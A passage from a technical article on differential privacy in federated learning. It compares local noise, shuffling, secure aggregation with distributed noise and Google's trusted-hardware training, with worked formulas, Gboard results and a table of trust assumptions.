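The accuracy is also hard to reconcile with the stated noise. With the paper's learning rate, clipping limit, ε of 0.5 and δ of 0.02, its formula requires noise with a standard deviation of at least 24 on every weight in a protected layer. Weights in image networks are usually far smaller than 1, and averaging ten clients reduces the noise only to about 8. A network with that much noise in most of its layers could hardly classify 90% of photographs correctly. Either very few layers received noise, or the experiments used less noise than the formula requires.

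Li and colleagues also assume that the server is fully trusted, so their method is local only in the sense that the clients add the noise. The attacker they consider is another client who studies the shared model, and a trusted server could protect people from that client with far less noise.

### Counting every round

*EFFEKT*, published in August 2026, accounts more carefully for the total privacy budget. It describes a method for transferring what clients learn to a large pretrained model while each client trains only a small number of parameters. The tests with local noise used CompCars, a set of car photographs, with δ = 0.00001 and ε covering all 500 rounds. The table gives the share of photographs for which the model's first choice was right.

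| ε | Earlier method (FedPromo) | *EFFEKT* |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 35.8% | 43.0% |
| 50 | 34.7% | 39.6% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 39.0% |
| 5 | 31.0% | 35.6% |

With ε = 5, the new method does about as well as the old one without noise, so the better training makes up for the accuracy lost to privacy. Accuracy drops noticeably at ε = 2.5 and ε = 1.

These values of ε are lower than the ones that apply to the server, however. The calculation reduces ε because a random tenth of the clients take part in each round, but that reduction does not apply to the server, since the choice of clients is not hidden from it. With the noise that gives ε = 5 by this calculation, a client that joins about 50 of the 500 rounds would have an ε between 15 and 20 against the server.

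Accuracy at small ε has therefore improved mainly where about ten organisations each hold thousands of records and the guarantee covers one record. Pretraining also helps, because clients can then divide the privacy budget among fewer rounds or train fewer parameters. The language model that Behnia and colleagues fine-tuned is tiny compared with the models companies deploy in 2026, so their results do not show how much local noise would reduce accuracy at that scale.

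On phones, one guarantee has to cover all of the owner's data, and none of these experiments produced a useful model in that setting at a total ε near 1 against the server. The earlier calculation suggests that they had too few clients, since a single good average at ε = 0.5 took tens of millions, and Bhowmick and colleagues simulated at most 200 per round.

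## 2017 to 2026: other ways to do without a trusted server

Local privacy needs so much noise partly because the server can see which report came from whom. Three newer designs hide this from the server, so each phone can add less noise, but people have to trust an intermediary, the other phones taking part, or a chip instead.

### Shuffling

Shuffling, which a system called Prochlo introduced in 2017, puts an intermediary between the phones and the server:

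1. Each phone randomises its answer and encrypts the report so that only the server can read it.
2. The phone sends the report to the *shuffler*, which waits until it has a large batch.
3. The shuffler removes IP addresses and anything else that identifies the senders, puts the reports in random order and passes them on.
4. The server decrypts the reports and corrects for the noise as usual.

The server ends up with a million noisy answers and no idea who sent which. Erlingsson, Feldman and colleagues (2018), in *Amplification by Shuffling*, proved how much this helps. Suppose n people each send one report, using the same randomiser with a local ε of ε₀. The shuffled batch then satisfies central (ε, δ)-differential privacy with

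ε ≤ 12 · ε₀ · √(ln(1/δ)/n)

provided that n is at least 1,000, ε₀ is below 1/2 and δ is below 1/100. With a million people, ε₀ = 0.4 and δ at one in a million, the central ε is at most 0.018. It applies to the server as well as to outsiders, because the server never sees anything but the shuffled batch.

For larger ε₀ their general formula grows roughly as e^(3ε₀), and it soon stops being useful. With a million people it gives 0.13 at ε₀ = 1 but about 4.2 at ε₀ = 2, which is worse than having no shuffler. Feldman, McMillan and Talwar (2020), in *Hiding Among the Clones*, reduced the growth to e^(ε₀/2), the best possible:

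ε ≤ ln(1 + (e^ε₀ − 1)/(e^ε₀ + 1) · (8√(e^ε₀ · ln(4/δ))/√n + 8e^ε₀/n))

This holds for ε₀ up to ln(n/(16 ln(2/δ))), which is about 8.4 for a million people and a δ of one in a million. The table applies this result to the phone maker's epilepsy question.

| Local ε₀ | Central ε after shuffling, at most | Typical error in the count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.024 | 960 people |
| 2 | 0.063 | 430 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 140 |
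| 8 | 1.0 | 18 |

So if the phone maker wants ε = 1 against its own server, a shuffler cuts the error from 960 people to 18.

The proof shows how the other phones' reports hide Anna's. Suppose the server wants to know whether Anna's true answer is "yes" or "no". Under the local definition, every other phone could also send any report that Anna's might, with at least e^−ε₀ times the probability. Each other phone therefore behaves, with probability e^−ε₀, as if it had tossed a coin to pick one of Anna's two possible answers and randomised that. Feldman and colleagues call such a report a *clone*. At ε₀ = 8 there are about 335 clones among a million reports, split roughly evenly between the two answers. Chance shifts the split by about nine reports either way, while Anna's own report shifts it by one.

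The formula covers every randomiser, so it can overstate ε for a particular one. Feldman, McMillan and Talwar (2022), in *Stronger Privacy Amplification by Shuffling for Rényi and Approximate Differential Privacy*, found a tighter version, which gives 0.80 instead of 1.0. They later discovered an error in the proof and now claim that version only for certain randomisers, including Warner's method. For a yes-or-no question, one can also calculate ε directly, because the shuffled reports show only how many people said "yes". At ε₀ = 8, the random reversals make that number vary by about 18, while Anna changes it by at most one, which gives a central ε of about 0.2.

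Model updates gain less. If a million clients each send a million-entry update through PrivUnit at ε₀ = 8, the noise in the average is about 0.36 times as long as a full-length update, and the 2020 formula gives a central ε of 1.0. A trusted server could reach the same ε with noise about 0.008 times as long as a full-length update.

#### What shuffling relies on

The shuffler can see who sent each report but cannot read it, and the server can read the reports but cannot see who sent them. If the two combine their data, only the local guarantee still protects people, and it is weak at ε₀ = 8. If one company runs both, people have to trust it not to combine the data.

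Apple took that position when it told Tang and colleagues that it could not link records to people. The theorem partly supports Apple's reply. If 100 million phones each sent one emoji report at Apple's ε of 4, and Apple did break the links between reports and people, the central ε would be about 0.026 with δ at one in a billion. Erlingsson and colleagues make the same point about industrial systems in general. But each further batch of reports adds to the total privacy loss.

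The protection also depends on other people's phones randomising their reports, because a phone that does not randomise produces no clones. The reports must also look alike. Chrome's RAPPOR divided browsers into 32 groups with different hash functions, so shuffling would have hidden a report only among those from its own group, which would have made the central ε between five and six times larger. Erlingsson and colleagues show that the protection weakens gradually in such cases, because a set of n′ people whose reports look alike still gains a factor of about √n′.

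Apple and Google used shuffling for the statistics from their Covid-19 exposure notifications. Google also combined local noise with anonymous reports to find new words for Gboard, its phone keyboard. For US English, *Private federated discovery of out-of-vocabulary words for Gboard* (2024) gives a central ε of 0.315 and a δ of one in ten billion if the aggregation is anonymous.

### Secure aggregation

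Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only the sum of many updates, not any individual one. Google's *Predicting Text Selections with Federated Learning* (2021) describes using it to train the Android feature that guesses which words somebody is trying to select.

Bonawitz and colleagues' 2017 protocol hides each update behind random masks. Suppose three phones hold the numbers 4, 7 and 2, and all arithmetic wraps around at 100, like a clock with 100 hours. Each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number, which one phone adds to its own number and the other subtracts from its own. The first and second phones agree on 38, the first and third on 71, and the second and third on 15.

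- The first phone sends 4 + 38 + 71 = 113, which wraps round to 13.
- The second sends 7 − 38 + 15 = −16, which wraps round to 84.
- The third sends 2 − 71 − 15 = −84, which wraps round to 16.

The server learns nothing from any single message, since the masks make every value from 0 to 99 equally likely. The three messages add up to 113, which wraps around to 13, the true sum.

If the third phone loses its connection before it sends anything, the other two phones' masks no longer cancel and the sum is unusable. Every phone therefore splits the secrets behind its masks into pieces and gives them to the other phones at the start. When a phone drops out, enough of the others send their pieces for the server to rebuild the masks that didn't cancel and remove them from the sum. A dishonest server could claim that a phone had dropped out after receiving its message, and use the pieces to unmask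 that message. To prevent this, each phone adds one more mask of its own. The others will help the server remove a missing phone's shared masks or a present phone's own mask, but never both for the same phone.

The protocol takes several exchanges of messages, and the round fails if too many phones leave. *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (Wei, Nait-Abdesselam and Jammine, 2026) criticises it for needing careful synchronisation and being sensitive to dropouts.

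### Noise in small shares

An exact sum can still reveal one person's data, as the two average salaries revealed Rick's, so the phones have to add noise. With secure aggregation, each phone can add far less noise than it would need to protect its data on its own, because the server sees only the total.

In the earlier example, 1,000 clients sent million-entry updates at ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001. A trusted server would add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 14.1 to every entry of the sum. Instead, each client can add noise with a standard deviation of 14.1/√1,000, or 0.45, to every entry of its update. Because the variances add up, the noise in each entry of the sum also has a standard deviation of 14.1. The noise in the average then has length 14, the same as with a trusted server, compared with 446 if every client added enough for a local guarantee.

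A noise share of 0.45 gives almost no protection by itself. If the server could see one client's noisy update, it could tell two opposite updates apart 99% of the time, and the local ε would be about 28. So the noise protects people from the server only while the masks hide individual updates.

Masks need whole numbers that wrap round, so they can't be applied directly to Gaussian noise, which has decimals. In *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, Kairouz, Liu and Steinke (2021) have each client clip its update, even out the sizes of the entries, round them to whole numbers and add whole-number noise. The server then scales the sum back. The sum of such noise does not have quite the same distribution as its parts, which complicates the privacy proof. The designers also have to choose the range of numbers available before they wrap. A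 narrow range lets clients send less data but can ruin an entry whose sum exceeds it. Google later added distributed noise to its federated system, as Hartmann and Kairouz describe in *Distributed differential privacy for federated learning* (2023).

When phones drop out, the sum loses the noise they would have added. If 200 of the 1,000 clients leave, the standard deviation of the noise in the sum falls to 12.6 and ε rises from 0.5 to about 0.56. Colluding clients have the same effect, because they can tell the server what noise they added and the server can subtract it. If half of the clients collude, ε is about 0.72. If everyone except Anna colludes, the server can work out her noisy update, and her ε is back to 28.

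The usual remedy is to set the noise for the smallest number of honest clients the system must tolerate. If any 500 honest clients have to be enough, each client adds √2 times as much noise as before, which is a small increase compared with the noise that local differential privacy requires. This works only if the server cannot invent clients. A server that fills a round with 999 fake phones and one real one can recover the real phone's update, so someone other than the server has to verify that the phones exist.

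Hidden updates also make attacks by clients harder to spot. In experiments by Naseri and colleagues, a server stopped most backdoors by capping the length of each update, but a server cannot measure the length of an update it cannot see. *PRoVEFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) spreads the work over several servers, which jointly test the encrypted updates and discard suspicious ones. The updates stay private unless all the servers collude. The system runs up to 100 times faster than one earlier design of this kind and up to 10 times faster than another.

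Wei and colleagues also use several servers. Each client adds noise to its update, splits the result into random-looking pieces and sends one to each server. A single piece reveals nothing about the update, but computing the sum requires all the pieces, so one broken server can stop the round. Using several servers means that clients don't have to coordinate with one another, but users have to trust that the operators are independent.

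### Google's move to protected hardware

A *trusted execution environment* is a hardware-isolated part of a processor that encrypts the memory of the program it runs, so that even the machine's owner should not be able to read it. The chip can also sign a statement identifying exactly which code is running. A phone can check that statement, directly or through a chain of other statements, which lets it send its data to one particular program instead of to a company.

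Gboard has to learn common new words in more than 900 languages without learning rare private ones, such as passwords. Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* explains that Google first had phones add local noise before uploading, to protect people in case the server inspected their data, and then replaced that system with one that runs on protected hardware. *Improving Gboard language models via private federated analytics* (Sun and Sun, 2024) describes word discovery that already used such hardware. In *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, Lagzdin and Ramage (2025) applied the approach to learning how people use AI features on their phones.

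In September 2026, Daly, Xiao and colleagues, in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, extended it to training models:

1. Google writes a training program and publishes it in a public log, together with fingerprints of the software that will run it. This is the *access policy*.
2. A key service, which itself runs in protected hardware, creates the encryption keys.
3. The phone checks that the key service's software and the access policy are both in the log. It then encrypts its training data, attaches the policy and uploads the result once.
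4. The key service gives the decryption key only to protected machines that run exactly the software named in the policy.
5. Those machines decrypt the data, train the model, add noise and release only the noisy model.
6. The keys expire after a set time, such as 30 days, although the service enforces this only on a best-effort basis.

The system also has to stop Google from repeating a round with fresh noise and averaging the results to cancel the noise, so the key service records how far training has progressed. If a program that releases a model every ten rounds crashes in round 206, it may restart from any round from 200 to 205, but no earlier.

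The guarantee is central differential privacy, since the data is exact until the program adds noise. The design also differs greatly from the original idea of federated learning, because the training data now leaves the phone, though in encrypted form. Google's researchers had changed their definition in 2024 to call learning federated if people control their data and which programs may use it, wherever the computing happens.

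#### Results on Gboard

Because phones no longer have to do the training, many more of them can take part. For a Japanese language model, the older system ran 3,000 rounds over 38 days, and only 8.5 million of the 35.5 million available devices contributed. Another 20.5 million never received work from the server, and 6.5 million received work but never finished it. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them.

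It can also plan each device's turns before training starts. An English model was trained on 11.8 million uploads over 5,000 rounds, with 6,500 devices in each round. No device took part more than three times, and its turns were at least 1,822 rounds apart. In the older system, a device could take part eight times, with turns as few as 561 rounds apart. To give the same privacy guarantee, the older system would have needed nearly twice as much noise, with a standard deviation of 9.54 times the clipping limit instead of 5.16.

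Google then tested an English model on live users, with 3.5 million devices in each group. The model had a privacy budget of 0.215 zCDP, compared with 0.641 for the one already in use. Typing speed and the rate at which people corrected suggestions did not get worse, and training took three weeks instead of two months.

The abbreviation zCDP stands for zero-concentrated differential privacy, another measure of privacy loss, usually written ρ. It is not ε. For one report with Gaussian noise,

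ρ = D²/(2σ²)

where D is again the distance between two possible updates. This is the average log-likelihood ratio used earlier to add up the cost of many training rounds. A standard formula turns ρ into an upper limit on ε:

ε ≤ ρ + 2√(ρ · ln(1/δ))

With δ at 10⁻¹⁰, a zCDP of 0.215 converts to an ε of about 4.7, and 0.641 converts to about 8.3. A third of the zCDP therefore gives a little over half the ε.

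These comparisons use Google's earlier federated system as the baseline, so they don't directly measure how local noise would have performed. The models are also small, with at most 10 million parameters. Daly and colleagues expect much larger ones to need graphics processors inside the protected hardware.

### Objections to trusting a chip

Google owns the machines, so the hardware has to withstand an attacker with full control of it. Encryption hides what is in memory, but in a *side-channel* attack the owner observes how long a program takes or which parts of memory it touches, and may be able to infer something about the data. Daly and colleagues accept that current hardware has known limitations, and cite a 2026 analysis of side channels in privacy software on such machines. They also acknowledge that the operator can see which encrypted uploads the program uses in each round. They suggest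 shuffling the uploads, or fetching more than the program needs, which would also permit a smaller privacy loss for the same noise.

Noise does not help against a side channel, because the attack happens before the program adds the noise. The exposed data would also be more sensitive than in ordinary federated learning. A server that defeats secure aggregation gets updates, from which it may or may not be able to reconstruct anything, while one that defeats the hardware gets what people typed.

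Portnoy and Klosowski (2026), in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, object on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, to relying on this hardware for AI features in messaging apps. People expect that only the participants can read a conversation, and end-to-end encryption supports that expectation with mathematics. Portnoy and Klosowski discuss messaging rather than federated learning, but a keyboard handles the same messages. Google makes the same distinction between mathematics and hardware in Kun (2026), *How Google is Making Private AI Practical with Homomorphic Encryption*, which promotes a method of computing directly on encrypted data on the grounds that its guarantees are purely cryptographic, unlike those of hardware. This method still requires much more computing than working on ordinary data, though the overhead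 is falling quickly.

The phone checks that the access policy is published in the log, but not that the program adds enough noise to protect privacy. Daly and colleagues print a sample program that adds a random whole number between −10 and 10 to a sum. Because the noise is bounded, a sum that is one higher can produce a result that the lower sum never could, so the program satisfies no finite ε unless δ is large. The program is only meant to show how the interface works, but a phone would accept a published program like it as readily as one that adds enough noise. Users therefore depend on someone reading and understanding the log.

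The best reply is that the earlier systems were harder to check. With a lot of effort, owners could inspect the software on their own phones, but they had no way to see what Google's server did. Now anyone, even without a participating phone, can read the program and rebuild the software from its source code to confirm that the fingerprints match. This is a strong answer to the worry that Google might quietly use the data for something else, but a much weaker one to the threat of an attacker inside Google's data centre or a government that orders Google to help.

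### The same count, five ways

The table uses the earlier example of a phone maker counting epilepsy cases among a million users. Each design limits what the company can learn to an ε of at most 1, as long as the trust assumptions in the second column hold. For shuffling and distributed noise, δ is one in a million. All five designs also depend on the phone's software following the protocol.

| Design | What people must trust | Typical error | If that trust fails |
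|---|---|---|---|
| Local noise | Nothing beyond the phone | 960 people | Not applicable |
| Shuffling | The shuffler not to collude with the server, and enough honest phones | 18 | Each person keeps a local ε of 8 |
| Secure aggregation with distributed noise | The encryption, and enough honest phones | About 4, or more with a margin for dropouts | The company sees almost exact answers |
| Protected hardware | The chip maker, and whoever checks the published program | 1.4 | The company sees exact answers |
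| Central noise | The company | 1.4 | The company, or a thief, has exact answers |

Local noise is still the better choice when the question is simple and the answer is common. For a trait that 300,000 of the million users have, no shuffler, protocol or special hardware is worth the trouble of running. Local noise also suits a collector that has no credible independent partner to run a shuffler, or whose users would not trust one. It suits facts that could still harm people decades later, too. Somebody may copy an encrypted upload today and break the encryption in 20 years, but a randomised answer would still not reveal the truth with certainty.

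Designers can also combine local noise with another design. Feldman and colleagues point out that even a large local ε adds a layer of protection that the central model lacks. If the phones randomised their answers at ε = 8 before sending them to protected hardware, the error in the count would rise from 1.4 people to 18, and somebody who broke into the hardware would find only the randomised answers. Almost all of those answers would still be true, so for a yes-or-no question a smaller ε would protect people better, though ε = 4 would raise the error to 140 people. For a model with a million parameters, even ε = 8 would make the noise vector more than 40 times as long as the hardware alone requires.
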